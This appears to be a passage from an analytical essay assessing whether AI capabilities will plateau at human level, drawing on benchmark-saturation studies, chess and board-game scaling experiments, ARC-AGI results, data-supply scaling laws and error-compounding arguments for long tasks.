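Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used text benchmarks to find out how many could still separate the best models. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest that the test seems to allow. If the models are indistinguishable but may still have room to improve, they call the benchmark stagnant. Their index of saturation is

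S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. They found an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 10,000 questions. S is 0.82 with this adjustment, which counts as high saturation, but practically zero without it, because a two-point gap on 10,000 questions is much larger than chance would produce. When the researchers removed the adjustment, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of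 five, although the order from least to most saturated changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of saturated benchmarks.

Larger tests tended to be less saturated, as expected if imprecise scores are part of the problem. The share of saturated benchmarks was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the saturation index did not increase with age by a statistically significant amount in that comparison. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

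Akhtar and colleagues deliberately left human performance out of their definition of saturation. Models can all score above humans and still differ measurably, or cluster far below the human score. They also note that models clustered at a low score may separate again when a new kind of model arrives. Saturation therefore depends on the particular test and the models available at the time.

A limit on benchmark scores can come from the test, the task, or the model, and whatever raises the limit shows which one caused it. If correcting the answer key raises the highest possible score, as it probably did for FrontierMath, the test was at fault. If supplying more context raises it, the task left out information needed to answer, and only the part of the limit that depends on taste is permanent. If a larger or differently trained model can answer the same questions with the same information,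 the limit came from the earlier models.

Human ability doesn't directly set any of these ceilings. Even a flawless programmer would fail the broken problems in SWE-bench Verified. Human error matters when people write the answer key, because a correct answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong. That can hold a score down until someone corrects the key, but it doesn't stop a solver from answering correctly. On some tests, models already score higher than human experts.

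## Whether training on human work stops at human level

Faulty answer keys and missing context lower the scores of both people and models. A limit at human level needs a cause specific to models, and the obvious candidate is that they learn from human work.

Training rewards a language model for giving a high probability to whatever a person wrote next. Where people usually make a mistake, the model gets a lower loss by predicting the mistake than by predicting the right answer. The training text also contains nothing better than the best human work for the model to copy. More compute and data make the model imitate people more accurately, which brings it closer to human level but not past it.

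Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this argument. They imagine k experts who are equally likely to answer any given question. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A model with unlimited data and no restriction on its design gets the lowest loss by learning the average of the experts:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If the model answers with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. A model that learns from three chess players who find the best move 40%, 50% and 60% of the time will find it 50% of the time. Extra compute would not help, because the model already copies the experts perfectly. On this account the limit is even lower than the one in premise 3, because the model does worse than the best expert.

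The proof depends on two assumptions, and both can fail. One is that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In practice, people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a doctor is right about medicine 90% of the time and about cars 30% of the time, and a mechanic is the reverse. Each would score 60% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question. If each has written only about their own subject, a model that copies both will score 90%, although it is no more accurate about medicine than the doctor is. The other assumption is that the model picks its answers with exactly the probabilities it has learned.

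### Predicting people and being one

Another reply is that predicting a writer can take more ability than writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The page's author only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the text from left to right has to factor the product. If the primes have 100 digits each, a model that can't factor can do little better than guess the digits of the first one, for a loss of about 2.3 nats per digit, or 230 nats in all. A model that could factor would have almost no loss on these digits. A model can therefore still reduce its loss by getting better at a task that no person could do.

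Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. The results section of a paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the researchers learned only by running it. A person may take an hour to write a rap battle that the model has to predict as it goes along. Anyone can make up a nonsense word, but giving that word a 20% chance in advance would require a very detailed understanding of the person. Human mistakes are a similar case. Someone who can predict a friend's mistakes does not have to make them too.

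*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also claims that the training task is harder than being a human. Several commenters objected that this compares a task with a level of ability. People neither predict text perfectly nor do other human tasks perfectly, so both leave room above the human level. One commenter suggested comparing thresholds instead. Predicting text well enough to function as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting it almost perfectly. The critics still accepted that the objective keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant only that training a system on such a task does not guarantee that it will stop at human competence.

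That answers the claim that a model has no reason to exceed people, but it doesn't show that any real model will. As another commenter pointed out, the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system can reach, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers. Superhuman prediction may also lower the loss very little. If one such prime appears in every billion tokens, failing to predict it adds 0.0000002 nats to the average loss, and almost any other improvement would lower the loss more.

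Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests how a model could become better than its examples. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space it would need for the general method. It can't store every addition on the web, so with enough varied examples, learning the method takes less space than memorising them. A model that had learned the method could add numbers that nobody had added before, without copying the mistakes in its examples. Branwen offers this as a conjecture about why large models generalise. It also concerns a method that people already know, so it explains less readily how a model could discover something new than how it could be more reliable than people.

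*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that, at the level of description where a model predicts tokens, a person predicts their next sensation. Few would conclude from this that a person can never do anything beyond what their sensations have shown them.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the other assumption of the proof, that a model answers with the probabilities it has learned. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the chess website Lichess. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three difficulty levels,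 and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability it learned. Near zero, it almost always plays the likeliest move. At 0.001, the models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1450 and 1500, respectively. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 would score about 93% against one rated 1000. The third model did not exceed the players it had learned from.

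Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Suppose weak players in some position play the best move 40% of the time and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also plays the best move 40% of the time. Near zero, it plays that move almost every time, because no single mistake is as common as the best move. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for one expert who makes random mistakes, and for several experts who are each good at different things.

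For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of positions in which it chose the best move, as judged by Stockfish, from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions. The model gained mostly by avoiding occasional blunders.

A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a model at a temperature near zero makes it every time, which is worse than picking one of the players at random. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model did no better than the players it was trained on. In positions common enough to compare, the players rated up to 1500 varied less in their choices than the weaker groups did. Players rated 1000 may play like 1500-rated players who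 sometimes slip, but this doesn't seem to hold between players rated 1500 and 2000.

If "human level" means the level of the best individual in the training data, this experiment refutes premise 3, at least for weak chess players. But a similar limit remains slightly higher, at the level of the crowd with its random errors removed. More compute would not raise that limit, because a model that copied the crowd perfectly would still make the mistakes its members share. Zhang and colleagues warn that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

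### Games learned without human examples

A program can learn without human examples if something else shows whether it has succeeded. In board games, the rules determine who won. AlphaZero, a learning method from DeepMind, starts with a neural network that plays at random. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search of possible continuations, which leads to better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then trains on the resulting games, which makes the next round of searching stronger. The method uses no human games, so it shows what a scaling curve looks like when imitation doesn't limit performance.

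Researchers measure strength in these experiments with Elo ratings, which predict the score of player i against player j as

Eᵢ = 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A rating lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The rating scale has no upper limit, but in any particular game nobody can do better than perfect play.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. An existing program called MoHex plays perfectly on the board sizes used, 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, so Jones could measure how far each model was from perfect play. On every board size, the best rating at each level of compute was flat at first, at the level of random play, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute until it levelled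 off at perfect play. While ratings were rising, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about 70% of games.

Ratings rose smoothly, though Jones had wondered whether they would jump at some point, as if a model had hit on a key insight. Increasing the board size by one multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Even on the largest board, a model reached perfect play in just under three hours on a single graphics card.

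Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They expressed the results as playing strength γ, where the Elo rating is 400 log₁₀ γ. In both games,

γ ∝ C^0.55

so ten times the compute adds 220 points. The line stayed straight until the programs were close to perfect play, or in Pentago to the level of a nearly perfect benchmark player.

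Neither of these studies marks human strength on its curves. But the programs began with random play and ended at or near perfect play, so they must have passed through every human level. The curves have no kink or plateau on the way up. The one exception would be a game so simple that good human players already play it perfectly, such as Hex on a 3 × 3 board. There the curve would flatten at human level, but only because no better play is possible.

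Self-taught players can also stall before they reach perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, networks above a certain size played worse than smaller ones. The Oware networks had not reached the limit of perfect play, since networks trained with different settings earned higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions turn up unusually often in training. The largest networks got better at these positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more. The decline therefore came from the mix of positions the programs trained on, none of which humans had supplied.

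Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 results for Go programs. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. The best chess program they describe had a rating of 3547, 665 points above the highest rating any person has achieved, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. On the fitted line, gaining those 665 points takes about 560 times as much computing power, the same multiple as a 665-point gain at lower ratings.

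This evidence is looser than the experiments. It concerns the computing power that programs used while playing, whereas Jones varied the compute used in training. Programs also improved for reasons other than computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on a 1994 home computer would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It took a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him in the 1990s. In Go, individual programs were typically about 400 points off the fitted line, so a modest bend at human level could have gone unnoticed. The fit was much closer in chess.

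### How long the crossing took

The research group AI Impacts has compiled dates for when programs entered and left the range of human skill. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020), Katja Grace puts the start at 1957, when a program played at about beginner level, and the end at 2006, when the program Rybka passed the highest human rating. The table adds dates for draughts from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and for Go from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

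| Game | Beginner level | Superhuman level | Years between | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | ratings still rising in 2020 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | perfect play in 2007 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 | a stronger version within months |

The ratings of chess programs show no slowdown at the top of the human range. They rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then to 3558 in 2020, or 47 points a year. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) also describes the rise from the mid-1960s to 2011 as "strikingly linear". For most of those decades, programs could beat casual players but lost to champions, so an observer could easily have inferred a ceiling just below the best human play.

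The first of those rates is uncertain because the rating for 1957 comes from a graph whose sources Grace could not find. Ratings far above human level come mostly from games between programs, so they compare programs with people only indirectly. Progress per year also combines faster hardware with better methods, so it does not show how much one would have to improve to produce a given gain if the other stayed constant.

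Programs can cross the range of human skill much faster in other fields. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that they took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft, and three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in classifying images from the ImageNet collection.

### Language models against test-takers

Language models are a less clean test than board games. They start by imitating human text, but developers then train many of them further by reward. If one of those models scores above human level, that shows that the combination can exceed people, but not that imitation alone can.

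ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning from 2025, is useful here because it relies little on stored knowledge. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the test's successor, more than 400 people without special training helped calibrate ARC-AGI-2, taking about five minutes per task on average.

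In May 2025 the best model score was 3.0%, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) advises treating scores below 5% as noise. By December, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task. The best verified score reached 92.5% in July 2026. Official scores come from tasks that are not public, which reduces the chance that a model has seen the answers.

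The human test-takers averaged 60%, and the best models passed that average between December and July. Three dates are too few to show the shape of the curve, but scores would have stopped at 60% if models were limited to the average test-taker's level.

Human performance on ARC-AGI-2 is also often given as 100%, and by that standard the models had not caught up. The figure means that each task was solved by at least two people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between 2 and 10 people attempted each task, and the designers had removed tasks that fewer than two people solved. If ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a task, at least two of them will succeed 99.8% of the time. A score of 100% therefore describes the combined results of a panel on tasks selected because people could solve them, and no individual needs to have come close to it.

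The human baselines for the earlier ARC-AGI-1 differ in the same way. Two people who attempted its private tasks scored 97% and 98%. In a larger study, *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people recruited online attempted each public task, with three tries per person, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. That result shows that the tasks are within human ability, but it is not a typical person's score.

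None of these people were experts, and abstract grid puzzles have no recognised champions to compare models with. The successor test, ARC-AGI-3, also compares models with ordinary test-takers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The GPQA science questions mentioned earlier have a stronger baseline, since they compare models with experts in the field, and the leading models outscored those experts.

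In 2026, AI systems solved some of the open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. If nobody had published a solution to a problem, a system could not have copied one from its training text, though it could still have built a new proof from known methods. It is harder to tell whether the systems surpassed human experts, since a problem may stay open because few people have tried it. A solution shows that a system has done something beyond the best people in the field only if many experts had tried the problem and failed.

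### Where the imitation argument still has force

The clearest results all come from tasks whose answers can be checked. A game of Hex has a winner, a grid is right or wrong, and a proof is valid or invalid. A reliable check lets developers train a model on its own successful attempts and lets researchers show that the model has surpassed people. Literary essays and choices of research question often have no such check. The lack of evidence that models exceed people at such work could mean that they don't, or that nobody knows how to measure it.

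Premise 3 is easier to defend where no check exists, because developers then have to rely on human examples or on human judgements of the model's work. Examples limit the model because they contain mistakes that people share. Judgements raise the limit, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce, as an editor does with a gifted novelist. But training on judgements doesn't reward improvements that the judges can't see, and it may reward errors that they miss.

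In the evaluations that Romero and colleagues cite, people also still outperformed models on tasks with many steps. Some of those tasks have checkable results, so a lack of checkable results can't fully explain the gap. A limit caused by imitation should remain after developers add other training signals only if those signals can't improve the skill. For premise 3 to hold in general, this would have to be true of every kind of work, including the kinds in which models have already outperformed their human comparison groups.

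## Whether a limited supply of text makes the compute bill unbounded

When only human work can guide training, a model depends on the finite amount of text people have written. If the supply of text is fixed, the scaling laws do imply that the compute requirement grows without bound as the loss approaches a limit above the text's irreducible loss.

In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a larger model shrinks only the parameter term, A/N^α. If D is fixed, the loss of ever larger models approaches

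E + B/D^β

and cannot fall below it. Epoch AI estimates the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10¹⁴. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the data term is then 410.7/(3 × 10¹⁴)^0.28 = 0.036, so the limit is about 1.726, compared with a floor of 1.69. Reaching a loss L above that limit takes

N = (406.4/(L − 1.7263))^(1/0.34)

parameters. The last column of the table shows the compute needed if fresh text were unlimited and the developer always chose the best split.

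| Target loss | Parameters, with 300 trillion tokens | Compute, with 300 trillion tokens, FLOP | Compute, with unlimited text, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 2.8 trillion | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.74 | 14 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 1.73 | 670 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 6.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 1.727 | 90 quadrillion | 1.6 × 10³² | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 1.7263 | no finite number | no finite amount | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

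The shortage of text hardly affects the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.75. But lowering the target from 1.73 to 1.727 multiplies the compute needed by about 135, whereas with unlimited text it would less than double.

Under the formula, a larger model can only partly make up for missing text. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the data term is 55% of the reducible loss, so an infinitely large model trained on the same text would remove the other 45%. Growing the model and data in balance would achieve the same improvement with 50 times the compute, regardless of the initial stock of text.

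Whether this limit rules out human-level work depends on the loss such work requires. Barnett and Besiroglu propose one standard, based on how long a model can write before a judge identifies it. After about 2,400 tokens, a judge who misses 98% of the evidence (a slowdown of 50) would identify even an infinitely large model trained on the whole stock. To go unidentified for 10,000 tokens, the model would need at least 160 times the stock, so by this standard no amount of compute is enough. But with the constants from the later replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, 1.6 times the stock would be enough. The standard is also stricter than most work requires.

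### How data became the constraint

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found a data limit that didn't depend on a shortage of text. In their most efficient training runs, data grew only 1.8 times when compute grew tenfold. By their own results, it needed to grow about 3.5 times to avoid overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. As compute grew, models trained this way would therefore end up with too little data to avoid overfitting, even if developers could get as much text as they wanted.

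This is why their laws for compute and data cross, at a loss of about 1.7 nats. The model at that point would have about a trillion parameters and be trained on about a trillion tokens. They conjectured that it would have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text, so transformers, the type of network behind current language models, could not improve further.

Later work undermined the conjecture by making data grow faster with compute. If data grows as C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, the 2020 data law lets loss fall as C^−0.0475, almost as fast as the C^−0.050 of the compute law. The early crossing came mainly from using so little data. The estimate of 1.7 is close to the later floor of 1.69, but the two figures come from different texts and tokenisers, so the match proves little.

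The new advice made the supply of text more important. According to Epoch AI's summary, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that high-quality training data would soon become a bottleneck. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula supports this for Gopher, whose limited data added five times as much to its loss as its limited parameter count did. Developers had been adding parameters, although more data could have lowered the loss further.

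*Chinchilla Scaling*, the replication, lists nostalgebraist's post "chinchilla's wild implications" among works that used the original, poorly fitted formula. With the corrected constants, Gopher still had more to gain from additional data (0.13 nats) than from additional parameters (0.05). Chinchilla would have gained about 0.08 nats from either, whereas under the original formula it had twice as much to gain from data. The post was right about the models of 2021 but overstated how much data mattered for a model trained like Chinchilla.

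### How much text there is

Epoch AI estimated the size of the web from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, and four bytes per token. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each one, the estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Epoch AI then assumed that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough for training once duplicates are removed, and that repeating this text during training could make it as useful as up to five times as many tokens. The resulting figure of 300 trillion therefore includes the benefit of repetition and overstates the number of different tokens.

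Epoch AI estimates that stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens (90% interval), with an 80% chance that it will be fully used between 2026 and 2032. The median year is 2028, when a training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers could exhaust the stock as early as 2025 if they train small models on a lot of text to make them cheaper to run.

The same researchers predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed the forecast mostly because existing text turned out to be more usable than they had assumed. Carefully filtered web pages proved as useful as books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and models could be trained on the same text several times, which raised it another two to five times.

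The claim that public text as a whole has already run out is hard to defend unless newer models have used far more than Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the supply. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* reports that Elon Musk has claimed AI developers have exhausted all human data, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined disputes that description, but it may be true of the best text that is easy to collect.

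Private text would help less than its size suggests. Epoch AI estimates that text from social media platforms and messaging apps would bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, which would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. Even if all of it were as useful as the public stock, having ten times as much text would lower the limit only from 1.726 to 1.709. Probably no developer could use all of it, because privacy law restricts its use, its quality is lower, and it is divided among competing companies.

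### What repetition buys

Developers can also train on the same text more than once, and each pass is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues put a discounted data count into the 2022 formula. If U is the number of different tokens, k is the number of epochs and r is a fitted constant, the effective data is

D′ = U + U·r·(1 − e^(−(k − 1)/r))

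If r is 14, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the original text, forty epochs about 14 times, and endless repetition 15 times. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that the effective data can never exceed (1 + r)·U. Repetition therefore lowers the limit on loss without removing it, and fifteen times the effective data cuts the data term by a little more than half.

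Later experiments found that too much repetition makes a model worse, which this formula cannot predict. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs. They measured the value of repeated text as the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

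For 500 million unique tokens, their fitted law puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, using more compute for a larger model, more epochs or both would raise the loss. A developer who keeps to this recipe would therefore have no reason to increase compute without bound.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, built the same effect into a general formula:

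L(N, D, T) = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

D now counts each distinct training example once, and T counts every example the model sees, including repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which is ln V if there are V possible tokens. The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting.

With unlimited training on fixed data, the second part of h disappears. The first part falls as the model grows and the third part rises, so the best size is where their sum is lowest:

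N* = (αaD^δ/(γc))^(1/(α + γ))

A model larger than N* does worse, even with infinite compute. More data raises N* and lowers the best attainable loss.

Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on nine sets of training runs, covering images, physics simulations and language. They fitted the formulas to some of the runs in each set and predicted others that used more compute or more data. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. On Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, the only published language set with repeated data, it predicted the runs that used the most compute with an error of about 6%, compared with 8% for Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. But the four sets that Bryant and Liu produced themselves took only 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, about a hundred-thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute. The constants in their formula also apply only to the training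 recipe used in the fit.

A change of recipe can make the overfitting go away. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gave themselves 200 million tokens of web text and as much compute as they liked. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, as Bryant and Liu's formula would predict. The team then increased weight decay, a constant pull of the parameters towards zero that discourages memorisation, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Now loss fell steadily with size:

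L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions. They next trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the limit further. The table gives their estimates of the best loss for each method on the same 200 million tokens.

| Method | Best loss, with unlimited compute |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger models | 3.43 |
| Averages of ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 |

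The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last figure, which is an extrapolation. But averaging five actual models with 1.4 billion parameters each already matched the standard method with 3.75 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula puts the lowest possible loss for 200 million tokens at 3.64. The comparison is loose because the texts differ, but it suggests that better methods can get below the formula's limit for a given amount of text.

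For premise 1, these results mean that each method still has a limit at a fixed amount of data. They count against premise 4, because changing the method moved that limit without any new text. Kim and colleagues tested their methods on up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fits suggest that the saving would be about the same for larger collections. If the saving held at 300 trillion tokens, nearly 200,000 times as many as in their largest test, the limit of 1.726 would fall to about 1.713.

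### Synthetic text, other media and better selection

Models can also write their own training text. Epoch AI cites a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. The problem is the quality of such text rather than the quantity. A model that trains on the output of earlier models can lose the rarer features of human writing, and after several rounds its text becomes uniform and unrealistic. Some studies found that training on more model-written text brought diminishing or negative returns. Mixing in human text reduces the damage.

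By the data processing inequality, text that a model writes without outside help can't contain more information about human writing than the model took from its training data. Even so, Kim and colleagues found that synthetic text can help a model make better use of the original data. They had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model did much better than the first and matched the limit of 3.43 that they had estimated for infinitely large single models. One proposed explanation is that the new model in effect combines what two separately trained models have learned.

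The inequality does not apply in the same way when something outside the model, such as a proof checker or the rules of a game, checks its output, because each check adds information. Consistent with this, Epoch AI finds that the evidence that synthetic data helps is strongest in mathematics, programming and games, and much less clear for ordinary language.

Epoch AI estimates the stock of images at 300 trillion tokens and of video at 1,350 trillion, counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, and judges this too little to prevent a shortage. Some evidence suggests that training on an even mix of text and another medium helps with both. Scientific collections such as genome data are far larger, but nobody has shown that they make a model better at language. Code is a more established supplement. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues were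 able to scale about twice as far by adding it.

The evidence on selecting better text is mixed. The studies in which selection beat the power law suggest it can change the exponent as well as the amount of useful data. For language models, Epoch AI expects modest gains. It cites one study in which selection helped about as much as adding 20% more data, and another in which it helped less than tripling the data. At Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent, 20% more data lowers the data term by only 5%. But filtering also allowed Epoch AI to raise its estimate of the stock of text fivefold, so better selection has already mattered more than those two studies suggest.

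### How little text a child needs

People learn language from far less text than any of these models. A child who hears 20,000 words a day would hear about 95 million words by age 13, or 120 million tokens at Epoch AI's rate of 0.8 words per token. Llama 3's training set was about 125,000 times larger. The comparison would not change much even if the assumed 20,000 words were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

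Children also see, touch and act. At 30 tokens per second of video, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day takes in about 6 billion tokens by the age of 13, or one 2,400th of Llama 3's training set. But that rate may greatly understate what the eye takes in. A child can also test a guess by asking a question or dropping a cup. Evolution may also have supplied much of a child's preparation for learning, as *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argued. A model trained from random parameters has to get all of that from its data.

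Shlegeris and colleagues found that people do not reach a low loss, so none of this shows that a learner could reach one with so little text. Children can still hold a conversation, follow an argument and learn a new game without a low loss or trillions of words. The limit of E + B/D^β applies to a way of predicting text, so it does not determine how much text those abilities require.

Current methods are far from doing the same. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, about what the child in the example would hear in 22 years. Their best methods level off at a loss of 3.17 on that much text, but would approach about 1.9 with unlimited text. Nobody knows how much of that gap a better learning method could close.

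Some of the data requirement comes from the task itself. No learner can work out from general ability alone which drugs interact badly or what a court decided in a particular case, so a model needs either text that contains such facts or a way to look them up. A general-purpose model also needs to know them in far more subjects and languages than any child does.

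## Long tasks and the cost of reliability

A model that has learned every fact a task requires can still make mistakes while doing it. If a job has a thousand steps and any wrong step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.004% chance of completing the job. Some critics conclude that human-level work, which can take people days or months, would require an error rate per step so low that no realistic amount of training could achieve it.

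### Two versions of the argument

The best-known version comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing critic of language models. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes a slide from a talk he gave in September 2025. LeCun supposes that each token a model writes has a probability ε of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

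P = (1 − ε)^n

The slide calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an earlier thread, reposted on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun granted that training can reduce ε but said it cannot eliminate the problem. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun has also acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption.

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, reach a similar conclusion without a formula for steps. They start from the 2020 scaling laws and treat loss as error. Cutting the error tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times the resources at an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous, and 10²⁰ times at 0.05, the exponent for compute. Monte Carlo simulation, a random sampling method that scientists consider computationally demanding, needs only 100 times the resources for the same improvement.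 Coveney and Succi suggest that the exponents are small because neural networks turn well-behaved random inputs into outputs with more extreme values, which take far more data to estimate accurately. They think the same mechanism makes errors accumulate.

They define a wall as the point where more resources make results worse, as when a computer estimates the slope of a curve over ever smaller intervals until rounding errors take over. By this definition, and despite the paper's title, language models have not hit a wall, because their exponents are still positive ("wall-free, for now"). They object instead to the amount of resources that further improvement requires. They also admit that equating loss with error is not entirely correct. Doing so overstates the resources needed, as in Ord's scaling paradox, because it counts the irreducible loss as error. Under the 2022 formula, cutting the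 reducible loss tenfold takes about 3.3 million times the compute, which is a large increase but far below 10²⁰.

### From error rates to task lengths

Setting LeCun's formula equal to one half gives the length that a model completes half the time:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5/ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 70 tokens if its error rate is 1% per token, and one of about 700 tokens if its error rate is 0.1%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows tasks ten times as long. These lengths are 0.69 divided by the error rate. For a success rate s other than 50%, −ln s replaces 0.69. It is 0.22 for 80% and 0.01 for 99%, so a model with an error rate of 0.1% completes a 693-token task half the time, but only a 10-token task 99% of the time.

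If ε falls with compute C as C^−γ, the length grows as C^γ, and the compute needed for a task of n steps grows as n^(1/γ).

| Exponent γ | Compute for twice the length | Compute for ten times the length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |
| 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| 0.154 | 90 times | 3.3 million times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |

The first three exponents describe loss, and the error rate per step need not follow any of them. But every entry is finite, so premise 2 fails for any task with a finite number of steps. Only a task that never ends needs an error rate of zero. A project with a million steps needs an error rate of about 7 in 10 million per step for an even chance of success.

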